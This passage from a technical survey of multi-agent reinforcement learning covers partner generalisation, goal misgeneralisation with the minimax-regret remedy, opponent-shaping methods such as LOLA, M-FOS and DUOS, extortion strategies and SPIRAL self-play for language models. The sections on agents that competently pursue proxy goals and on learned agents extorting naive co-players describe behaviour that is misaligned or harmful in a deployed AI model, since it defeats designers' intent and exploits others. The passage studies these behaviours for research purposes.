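where $S$ is the team's return when agent $\pi_c$ works with partner $\pi_p$ in kitchen $m$, $z_t$ is the agent's memory of the episode so far, and $a_t$ is its own action. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the agent can't predict it well without learning something about the partner. Cross-play scores dropped clearly when Zhang and colleagues removed this term.

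The first experiment used a foraging game in which both agents must stand on the same goal, out of two. All methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. When the goals moved, self-play and fictitious co-play failed, even though fictitious co-play had trained with many partners. CEC handled the new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both the positions and the partners were new, it earned about half as much as CECP. Either goal works equally well if both agents choose it, so agents trained only on varied environments still relied on a convention that a new partner might not share.

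In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, although the single-kitchen methods had trained there and CECP hadn't. It also beat CEC in the 100 new kitchens, where the single-kitchen methods failed. In a study with 73 people in two standard kitchens, CECP scored significantly higher than every other method, and people rated it the most adaptive.

The agent seems to adjust to its partner's skill. In one kitchen, a soup needs three onions, and the upper pot already has two while the right-hand pot has one. With a well-trained partner, the agent drops its onion in the nearer, right-hand pot, and the partner can add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it is more likely to fill the upper pot, so that at least one soup gets cooked.

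More varied partners probably don't explain the result. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same state, the CECP population scored 0.30, about the same as fictitious co-play, while a method called CoMeDi scored 0.43. Extra training might explain some of it, since the six partners and the final agent each trained for 3 billion steps, which in total is about seven times as many as one CEC agent.

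### Bounds for a changing team

These experiments measure what happens with new partners but give no guarantee. The linear model of Mahajan and colleagues, which bounds the effect of swapping one player, does, and it also covers other changes to a team. Each agent $i$ has a capability vector $c_i$ with $d$ parts, such as speed and accuracy, and an influence weight $a_i$. The weights add up to 1. Rewards and transition probabilities depend on the weighted sum of capabilities. For rewards,

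$$R(s) = \sum_i a_i\, \langle c_i, W s\rangle,$$

where the matrix $W$ says how much each capability counts in state $s$. Let

$$K = \frac{s_{\max} + \gamma\, d\, V_{\text{mid}}}{\gamma(1-\gamma)},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the largest total of the entries of $Ws$ in any state, ignoring signs, and $V_{\text{mid}}$ is half the highest value of any state for the original team. Mahajan and colleagues prove bounds for several changes:

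| Change | Bound |
|---|---|
| A substitute differs from player $i$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each capability | The best return changes by at most $K a_i \epsilon$ |
| The new team keeps the old team's policy | It earns at most $2K a_i \epsilon$ less than it could |
| The team misjudges every player's capabilities by up to $\epsilon$ | It earns at most $2K\epsilon$ less than it could |
| Player $n$ leaves | The best return changes by at most $K a_n$ times the largest difference between that player's capabilities and the weighted average of the others' |

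The constant can make these bounds useless. For example, with $d = 2$, $s_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the best possible return is 100. If a player with a quarter of the influence is replaced by one who differs by 0.1, the first bound allows the return to change by about 250, which is more than the best possible return. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the best possible return is 2 and the bound allows a change of 0.2, which is informative. In long tasks, the bounds are therefore mostly useful for showing which quantities matter.

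The last row of the table also shows a limit of the model. If one of five identical porters leaves, the bound is zero, which implies that the remaining four can carry everything the five could. But five porters may be able to carry a piano that is too heavy for four. The error comes from assuming that the weights always add up to 1, which means that adding identical porters can't increase what the group can carry.

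Mahajan and colleagues extend the results to rewards and transitions that are only roughly linear, which adds an error term, and to rewards that change smoothly with capability. All versions assume that the agents can identify the state. The second bound also assumes that the substitute follows the old team's policy for that position, so it too does not cover newcomers with other conventions.

Their experiments suggest that agents often fail to use what they know about their teammates. In a hunting game where predators must combine enough strength to catch their prey, agents trained with QMIX and VDN did better in new teams when they could see everyone's strength. But when the new teams included strengths that had never appeared in training, agents with this information did slightly worse than agents without it.

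### Goal misgeneralisation in a maze

The failures so far have mostly been failures of competence, where the agent can't get the soup made. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, like the kitchen robot that kept taking plates to the stove. It pursues a proxy goal, one that required the same behaviour as the intended goal in nearly all of training.

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 98 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always finds the cheese averages 1, while a mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.98. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best return, it may produce the second mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 per cent of the mazes after training, that mouse averages only 0.1, although it still reaches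 the corner just as skilfully.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) state this as a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the best policy for the proxy goal can fall short on the true goal. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the highest average return and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then the policies it could produce include one that pursues the proxy goal perfectly, though it won't necessarily produce that one.

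A designer that picks levels to maximize regret changes the agent's incentive. The mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the designer shows it only those mazes, and the mouse's return falls to 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels. This holds because an agent that can see which level it is in could in principle play each one perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and the trained policy's regret can't exceed $\varepsilon$ on any level.

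### The conditions and limits of the remedy

The guarantee requires that the designer can produce levels that separate the two goals, that the reward is correct in those levels, and that the designer finds the highest regret. If the designer falls somewhat short of the highest regret, the bound weakens in proportion. When the agent can't see everything about the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound must allow for it.

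Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze, with $\alpha$ set to zero and to values between 0.001 and 10 per cent. In the first maze, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse could learn to seek the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training had few keys and many chests, so grabbing every key was a good habit, but the test had ten keys and only three chests.

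Agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal unless separating levels made up at least about 10 per cent of training in the corner and chest mazes, or about 1 per cent in the dish maze. Much longer training helped only slightly in the dish maze. In the corner maze, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods avoided the wrong goal when 1 per cent of levels were separating. The best method was ACCEL using the true best return, supplied by a maze-solving program. Its agents avoided the wrong goal in every maze at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

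Most real tasks have no such program. When ACCEL estimated the best return from the agent's own record in the chest maze, it did worse than training on random levels. An agent rarely earns a high return by luck when there are only three chests, so the estimated regret was low in the levels the agent needed, and ACCEL chose other levels.

Replay also can't store a level that never comes up. At $\alpha = 0$, the methods failed unless ACCEL's edits could move the cheese away from the corner. So someone has to build a generator that can produce the separating levels, even if nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

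All three mazes contained a single agent, so these experiments did not test what happens when the misleading coincidence lies in a co-player's habits, as with the cook who never left the stove. A designer would then have to vary the co-player as well, as MAESTRO does. The condition on the reward may be harder to meet. If the reward function is wrong on some unusual levels, the agent may appear to have high regret there, and a designer that selects levels for high regret will keep choosing them.

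## Learning to cooperate when individual rewards favour defection

Varied partners and environments help an agent that earns less reward than it could. In a social dilemma, agents that each do what is best for their own reward all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, each fishing boat earns more by catching more, but if every boat does so, the fish stock collapses.

### Why independent learners defect

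The simplest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the payoffs below. The table shows one agent's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1 | −3 |
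| **Agent defects** | 0 | −2 |

Cooperating costs the agent exactly 1 whatever the other does, since it gets −1 instead of 0 or −3 instead of −2. If the agent cooperates with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the agent's expected payoff is

$$V^1 = -2 - p + 2q.$$

The derivative with respect to $p$ is −1 everywhere, so the policy gradient always points towards defection. Cooperating also raises the other agent's reward by 2, but this benefit isn't part of the first agent's gradient. Both agents therefore learn to defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. Better credit assignment doesn't help, because the gradient is already correct. Nothing here repays an agent for cooperating, whereas in the hidden gifts task a shared reward repaid the agent that gave up the key.

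### What repetition changes

If the same two agents play many rounds, each can make its behaviour depend on what the other did before. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates gets −1 every round, while one that always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round. With these payoffs, cooperating is the best response to tit-for-tat whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Two tit-for-tat agents are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, but so are two agents that always defect.

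Ordinary learning rarely finds the better equilibrium. Suppose a co-player responds only to the agent's last move, and its probability of cooperating is $d$ higher after the agent cooperates than after it defects. By cooperating, the agent loses 1 now and gains $2\gamma d$ in the next round. At $\gamma = 0.96$, the gain outweighs the loss only if $d$ is above 0.52. If the co-player's two probabilities start at random between 0 and 1, $d$ is that large only about 11 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the agent learns to defect, and the co-player then has no reason to cooperate either.

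An agent also has little reason to learn to reciprocate. Rewarding cooperation and punishing defection benefit an agent because its co-player learns from them, but an agent trained with an ordinary policy gradient, known as a naive learner, treats the co-player's policy as fixed. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues' naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to the score for constant mutual defection.

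### LOLA

Opponent shaping is the name for methods in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what others learn. The "opponent" can be any co-player, including one that the agent would like to cooperate with. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with a method called LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. Instead of maximising $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, its return against the co-player's current parameters, a LOLA agent maximises

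$$V^1(\theta^1,\; \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

its return after the co-player has taken one naive learning step of size $\eta$. That step depends on $\theta^1$, so the agent can differentiate through it. For small steps the update direction is

$$\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\!\top}\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

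The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures how the agent would benefit if the co-player changed, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ measures how the agent can alter the direction in which the co-player learns.

A simple case shows how this leads to reciprocity. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability $a$ after a defection and $a + r$ after a cooperation, so $r$ measures how strongly it reciprocates. The co-player cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Over a long game without discounting, the average payoffs are

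$$V^1 = -2 - (a + rq) + 2q, \qquad V^2 = -2 - q + 2(a + rq).$$

A naive agent lowers both $a$ and $r$, because raising either makes it cooperate more often. But the co-player's gradient is $2r - 1$, so the co-player learns to cooperate if $r$ is above one half. LOLA's second term corrects for this by adding $2\eta(2-r)$ to the gradient for $r$. With $r = 0$, $q = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the naive gradient is −0.5 and the correction is 2, so the agent becomes more reciprocal. The correction for $a$ is zero, because cooperating unconditionally doesn't change what the co-player learns. The agent therefore moves towards cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection, as in tit-for-tat. In a one-shot game there is nothing to reciprocate, so the correction is zero and LOLA learns to defect.

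In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged a reward of −1.06 a round and played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time. When they estimated the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17.

The Coin Game is a harder test. Two players, red and blue, move around a three-by-three grid and earn 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80 per cent of the coins they picked up were their own colour. This share fell to about 60 per cent when each agent had to estimate a model of the other from its actions.

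When LOLA plays a copy of itself, it also wrongly assumes that the copy is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped, and proposes learning updates that are consistent with each other. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses a different weakness, which is that LOLA's result depends on how the designer parameterises the policy.

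### Shaping across many episodes

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, extend this to a long series of episodes with a method called M-FOS. They treat the whole series as one larger game, in which a single step is an entire episode of the original game:

1. The M-FOS agent observes both players' current policies, $\phi^1_t$ and $\phi^2_t$.
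2. It chooses the policy that it will play in the next episode.
3. The co-player updates its own policy by its usual learning rule.
4. The two play the episode, and the agent's return in it counts as the reward for one step.

The agent trains a higher-level policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise the total over all $T$ episodes:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} V^1(\phi^1_t, \phi^2_t)\right], \qquad \phi^1_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \phi^1_t, \phi^2_t).$$

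This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the agent doesn't need to differentiate through the co-player's learning or know its learning rule. However, it must train with co-players that are reset many times. The table gives Lu and colleagues' average payoffs in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

| Agent | Co-player | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
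| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Foerster and colleagues found no gain from looking one step further ahead against LOLA, and took this as a sign that LOLA is hard to exploit. The version of M-FOS that Lu and colleagues trained with a genetic algorithm does exploit it, but the version trained with PPO does not, scoring −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02.

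M-FOS can take whole policies as input and output when each policy is five probabilities, but not when policies are large networks. In the Coin Game, it therefore sees only the play of the last episode. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies the method further into SHAPER, a single policy whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

### Aligning advantages

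Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, introduced, reduces shaping to a small change in the policy gradient. It assumes that each co-player tries to maximise its own return and chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$. An agent can then influence the co-player by changing how much its actions are worth. The agent replaces its advantage $A^1_t$ with

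$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k\right) A^2_t,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the co-player's advantage at the same step. The sum in brackets shows how well things have recently gone for the agent. If they have gone well, the agent reinforces actions that benefit the co-player, and if they have gone badly, it reinforces actions that hurt it.

Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.3 for the agent and 1 for the co-player, and $\beta\gamma$ is 1. If the agent's past advantages sum to 0.5, then $A^*_t$ is 0.2 and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action, but if they sum to −0.5, $A^*_t$ is −0.8 and the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. Duque and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the policy, LOLA's correction also multiplies the two agents' advantages. For more than two agents, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent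 Shaping* (2026) gives a version that sums the last term over all co-players.

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment played close to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Duque and colleagues also tested the method in a bargaining game, a type of task also used for language-model self-play. Each agent bids between 0 and 5 for items that are worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. Ordinary PPO agents bid high for everything and got little. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well together, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted an agent that always bid 5.

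Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term leaves Nash equilibria unchanged. This result offers limited reassurance, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the term does not move agents away from it once they have settled on it.

### Learning-aware policy gradients

Shaping across episodes creates a credit assignment problem. A co-player usually learns from a batch of games played in parallel, so one action in one game has only a small effect on its next update, but that update affects all the later games. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derive the correct gradient for $B$ parallel games:

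$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b,t} \nabla \log \pi(a^b_t \mid h^b_t)\; \frac{1}{B}\left(R^b_{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R^{b'}_{\text{later}}\right)\right]$$

Here $h^b_t$ is everything the agent has seen in game $b$, including earlier episodes. $R^b_{\text{now}}$ is the reward from the rest of the current episode in that game, and $R^{b'}_{\text{later}}$ is the reward from all later episodes in game $b'$.

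Suppose an act of cooperation lowers an agent's reward by 1 now but raises its later reward by 0.02 in each of 100 parallel games. An agent that counted only its own game would see a net loss of 0.98. The formula counts all 100 games and gives a net gain of 1. Meulemans and colleagues call the method COALA-PG. When they trained the same network with the M-FOS update, which gives too much weight to the current episode, the whole group defected.

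They also tried a two-player game in which apples grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Each player would rather pick apples while the other cleans, and each can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. COALA-PG agents earned more together than agents trained with earlier model-free methods, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less. Naive learners cleaned more than the COALA-PG agents they played with, but still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods.

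### What an agent has to know about the other

The newest of these methods tries to shape opponents' learning with very little information. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to decide how another should learn. The first network, called DUOS, takes a record of the last match as input and changes the second network's probability of cooperating in each situation. DUOS is trained to achieve a high return over a whole series of matches. In training, it plays against copies of itself 40 per cent of the time, naive learners another 40 per cent, and agents that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect the remaining 20 per cent.

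| Method | What it uses about the co-player when it learns |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters, or a model fitted to observed actions; rewards; an assumed learning rule |
| M-FOS | Policy in matrix games; observed play and rewards in the Coin Game |
| Advantage Alignment | Observed actions and rewards |
| COALA-PG | Observed play over many episodes |
| DUOS, once trained | Observed actions in each match |

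The last two methods require the least from an unfamiliar co-player, but in both, the agent must first train with co-players that are also learning. If those co-players learn very differently from the ones the agent meets later, its attempts to shape their learning may not work.

These differences matter for language models, whose developers often keep the weights private. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), LOLA's main limits are that it must know the opponent's learning rule, relies on noisy higher-order derivatives and has a short horizon. Methods that learn from past play avoid all three. Meulemans and colleagues used a recurrent network that takes a long history as input, and they suggest trying their approach with larger models of the kind that work well for language.

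Lee and colleagues also ran tournaments in five games, after checking each baseline against its published results. DUOS had the highest average score. It came first in the iterated prisoner's dilemma despite scoring less than its co-player in six of eight pairings, because mutual cooperation yields a higher score than narrowly beating a co-player when both score low. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results for Advantage Alignment or its predecessor, *LOQA* (2024), so they left both out. The failed reproductions make the original results less certain but don't prove them wrong.

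In the Coin Game, DUOS came third of five. Its learned rule had become almost identical to REINFORCE, so it wasn't shaping the other agents. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the form of the rule in that game, which could only rescale the ordinary update.

### Extortion

The same gradient that leads an agent to reciprocate can also lead it to exploit its co-player. In the simple case above, suppose the agent never cooperates after a defection and cooperates 60 per cent of the time after a cooperation. The co-player's gradient is $2 \times 0.6 - 1 = 0.2$, so the co-player learns to cooperate every time. The agent then averages −0.6 and the co-player −1.8. Compared with mutual defection, the agent gains 1.4 and the co-player 0.2, and this seven-to-one ratio stays the same however the co-player plays.

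William Press and Freeman Dyson described such extortion strategies in 2012. LOLA's formula can lead to one. With $\eta = 0.4$ and a co-player that always cooperates, the gradient for $r$ reaches zero at $r = 0.75$, and the agent stops there because further generosity would lose more reward than it gains.

M-FOS learned extortion without being given the strategy. Against a co-player that always switched to a near-best response, it averaged −0.71 and its policy closely matched an extortion strategy. Against a slower naive learner, it played something like tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and plain defection faster than the learner could adjust. DUOS does something similar. By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. When Lee and colleagues replayed the series with DUOS fixed at its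 final policy from the first match onwards, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. The learner's high rate of cooperation therefore depends on how DUOS changes its policy over the series.

A naive learner exploited by LOLA still did better than it would have with another naive learner, scoring −1.52 instead of −1.98, but one exploited by M-FOS did worse, scoring −2.14. M-FOS also left its naive partner worse off in the Coin Game. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes M-FOS as guiding a naive partner towards socially optimal cooperation. The partner did leave more of the other player's coins alone, but it scored −24.62 while M-FOS scored 44.26, whereas two naive learners had scored 4.25 each.

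Extortion stops working when both agents attempt it. If each agent cooperates 60 per cent of the time after the other cooperates and never after it defects, cooperation soon dies out and both get −2. Each could then gain 0.2 from every extra act of cooperation, because the other returns it often enough. Meulemans and colleagues observed that agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other.

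Whether agents learn to cooperate depends strongly on the mix of co-players in training. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, groups of learning-aware agents and naive learners reached stable cooperation, but groups of learning-aware agents alone stayed in mutual defection. Learning-aware agents learn from naive learners that reciprocity changes behaviour, and from each other not to demand too much. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits if it trains against naive learners and reciprocates if it trains with another M-FOS agent. Lu and colleagues had achieved this reciprocity by starting with naive co-players and gradually replacing them.

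DUOS trained with both kinds of co-player, and copies of it cooperated with each other in 93.4 per cent of rounds, and in 99.8 per cent by the end. Agents cooperated about as well in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from different training runs.

Agents trained mainly to exploit others can score very badly against each other. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. In Lu and colleagues' version, a driver gets −1 for swerving alone and −100 for a crash. LOLA learned to drive straight ahead, which worked against naive learners, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, which used a milder version, M-FOS and SHAPER also drove straight and had the lowest scores against copies of themselves. DUOS didn't give way to either of them, so it often crashed too.

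The replies therefore depend on which other agents are learning. A co-player could also refuse to be extorted. In the 60 per cent example, refusing lowers the co-player's reward by 0.2 a round and the extortioner's by 1.4. But the co-player has to recognise that the other agent can change its policy, which a naive learner never does.

### Melting Pot

Most of these tests use two players and a handful of known algorithms. Melting Pot, a set of games from DeepMind, tests how a group of agents copes with unfamiliar ones. The designer trains a group in one of the games, then places some of its members in a scenario, which is the same game with fixed background agents they have never met. Each scenario sets the number of trained agents. They may be the majority, in which case their own conventions can prevail, or a minority that has to adapt to the others. The score is the average return of the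 trained agents alone.

Duque and colleagues used a Melting Pot game called Commons Harvest, in which seven agents pick apples from six patches. An apple is more likely to grow back if there are others nearby, and it never grows back if there are none. Each agent does best by picking quickly, but if they all do so, the patches die. The agents see only the pixels around them, so they can't watch everyone at once. In the test, five copies of a trained agent played alongside two exploiters that took as many apples as they could.

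The best Advantage Alignment agent averaged 1.63 over two scenarios, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is a baseline trained for a billion steps. PPO reached 0.94, and PPO trained on the group's summed reward reached only 0.39. Recordings show that the Advantage Alignment agents kept more patches alive for longer. The low score for summed rewards suggests that training an agent to maximise the group's reward isn't enough when some members of the group don't pursue that reward.

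There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. Duque and colleagues chose the best of ten training runs, following the rules of a contest built on Melting Pot, so a typical run may do worse. The five trained agents were also copies of one policy, so they shared the same habits. And the unfamiliar agents were exploiters, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with unfamiliar agents that cooperate in a different way.

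### How cooperation breaks down with strangers

An agent that has learned to cooperate unconditionally is easy to exploit. The PPO agents trained on summed rewards in the bargaining game, for example, kept cooperating after the other agent had defected. Their training included no selfish co-players, so it gave them no incentive to learn how to respond to them.

Reciprocal agents have the opposite problem and may punish a co-player that means to cooperate. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and they then take turns defecting. Each averages −1.5 instead of −1. A more forgiving agent could cooperate 30 per cent of the time after a defection and always after a cooperation. The difference between these probabilities, 0.7, is still above one half, so the co-player still gains by cooperating, and a single mistake no longer leads to endless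 retaliation.

Other habits work only among the agents that developed them. M-FOS and SHAPER learned in training that others give way to threats, and crashed when they met agents that didn't. DUOS applied the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma to other games, with mixed results. It came third in chicken and fifth in the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. There it earned more than every co-player it met because it often took the safe hare, but it missed much of the larger shared reward.

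### Adapting without further reward

An agent that can tell cooperators from defectors could avoid some of these failures. *Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu, Guo and Fang, 2022) proposes GRSP, a method meant to let an agent tell them apart after training, when it no longer receives rewards.

In their version of the stag hunt, two agents that hunt the stag together get 2 each, an agent that hunts it alone gets −10, and an agent that hunts hare always gets 1. Hunting the stag is better on average only if the co-player joins in more than 11 times in 12. This is very unlikely early in training, so ordinary learners settle for hunting hare.

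GRSP learns the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average, and chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \Big[Q(o,a) + c_1(t)\,\Psi(o,a) + c_2(t)\,\sigma_+(o,a)\Big].$$

Here $o$ is the agent's observation, $\Psi$ is an average that gives extra weight to the best outcomes, and $\sigma_+$ measures the spread of the better half of the outcomes. Both bonuses favour the stag, whose best outcome is higher. The factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ shrink during training, so the final policy follows the ordinary average. Unlike the shaping methods, GRSP doesn't try to influence what the co-player learns.

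To adapt later, the agent also learns to predict its co-player's actions, using the same early layers of the network that it uses to choose its own. After training it can still see what the co-player does, so it keeps improving its predictions, which changes the shared layers and therefore its choices. The table shows average returns over ten-round games against a cooperative and a defecting co-player.

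| Game and co-player | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, cooperator | 20 | 20 |
| Stag hunt, defector | −100 | 0.65 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperator | 20 | 20 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, defector | −5 | −1.08 |

Without prediction, the agent hunted the stag alone in all ten rounds. With prediction, it scored 0.65, which corresponds to a little under one failed stag hunt per game before it switched to hare. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator loses 1, and the agent with prediction likewise cooperated with the defector about once per game.

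The benefit was much smaller in a grid game where two agents must catch a moving monster together. Against a defector, prediction improved the return only from −15.03 to −12.07. The method does not guarantee that better predictions lead to better choices, because the agent has no reward that would indicate whether a change in behaviour helped. The method probably works best when defection resembles behaviour the agent saw while its co-players were still exploring in training.

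Liu and colleagues trained the cooperative co-players with GRSP and the defectors with another algorithm, and tested no co-players whose behaviour fell between the two. A tit-for-tat player, or one that cooperates for a while and then defects, would be a harder test, because the agent would have to work out how its own behaviour affects the other player's.

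## Whether language models trained on games carry skills to other tasks

A language model reads and writes text whatever the task, so researchers can train it on a simple game and then test it on maths to see whether it has learned anything beyond the game. A soccer agent that controls the joints of a simulated body can't attempt an algebra problem, so researchers can test what it has learned only within one simulator.

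### Self-play in text

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had one language model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, queen and king. Each player gets one card, and they bet on who has the higher one. In the negotiation game, the players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, whose values differ between the players.

SPIRAL uses the self-play loop described earlier, except that the opponent is the current model instead of a frozen copy, and the model learns from both sides of every game. On its turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then its move. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The rules of the game decide who has won, so training doesn't need a judge, whereas debate does. Nobody grades the reasoning, and everything a player wrote during a game gets the same advantage.

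### A baseline for each role

The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an edge. If the first player's expected return is 0.2, the second player's is −0.2, because the rewards sum to zero. SPIRAL's role-conditioned advantage estimation takes this into account by keeping a separate baseline $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and role $p$. The baseline is a running average of the returns $R_p$:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\, b_{G,p} + 0.05\, R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

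With a baseline of 0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second, the first player's advantage is 0.8 for a win and −1.2 for a loss, while the second player's is 1.2 for a win and −0.8 for a loss. SPIRAL updates the baseline just before subtracting it, which makes every advantage 5 per cent smaller. A single baseline for both roles would have no effect, because the two players' returns always average zero.

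Without role baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 to 200 training steps, and the model answered with just a move, such as "bet". Its maths accuracy fell from 35 to 12 per cent. With role baselines, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates, but the baselines seem to remove little noise. If every game ends in a win or a loss, a baseline of $b$ lowers the average squared weight on an update from 1 to $1-b^2$, a reduction of 4 per cent when $b = 0.2$. By the end of SPIRAL's training, the first player won about 62 per cent of games, which implies a baseline of 0.25 and a reduction of 6 per cent. Single games may have been more lopsided than this average, but it still isn't clear why noisier updates should favour short answers.

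### Exam results

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on six sets of maths problems and two sets of questions on science and other subjects. None of these questions appeared in training. The table gives the average score over all eight sets. It also includes models trained to imitate 25,000 winning game transcripts that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced by playing against itself.

| Model | Before training | Imitation | SPIRAL |
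|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, trained to continue text, with little or no training in answering questions. The Llama model was trained to follow instructions, and the last was trained to imitate a stronger model's long reasoning. SPIRAL improved all five, but the base models gained 8 to 10.5 points and the other two only 1.4 and 2.0.

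The difference between SPIRAL and imitation is unlikely to be due to chance. Over three training runs, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5 after SPIRAL and 39.6 after imitation, with errors of about half a point. Doubling the number of transcripts didn't improve the imitation result. Still, imitation produced more than half of SPIRAL's gain on this model, so a large part of the benefit doesn't depend on competition.

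### Fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against fixed opponents to test whether the opponent has to improve along with the learner. Self-play on this one game raised the exam average from 34.0 to 43.4. Training against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite left it at 33.4, and training against Mistral-Small-3 lowered it to 29.6. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random.

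The win rates partly explain this. After 16 steps, the learner still won none of its games against Gemini, so it could learn very little from the results. After 384 steps it won 62.5 per cent, and Liu and colleagues argue that by then it was exploiting Gemini's fixed habits. In self-play, the model's win rate against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50 and 53 per cent. Liu and colleagues didn't try a series of fixed opponents of increasing strength, which would show whether self-play has benefits beyond keeping the games even.

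### Transfer to other games

The SPIRAL model's skills carried over to larger versions of the training games better than the imitation model's did. Liu and colleagues tested both models on five-by-five tic-tac-toe, five-card Kuhn poker and a negotiation over eight resources. The SPIRAL model's average win rate fell from 47.1 per cent on the original games to 36.1 per cent on the larger ones, while the imitation model's fell from 39.1 to 18.4 per cent.

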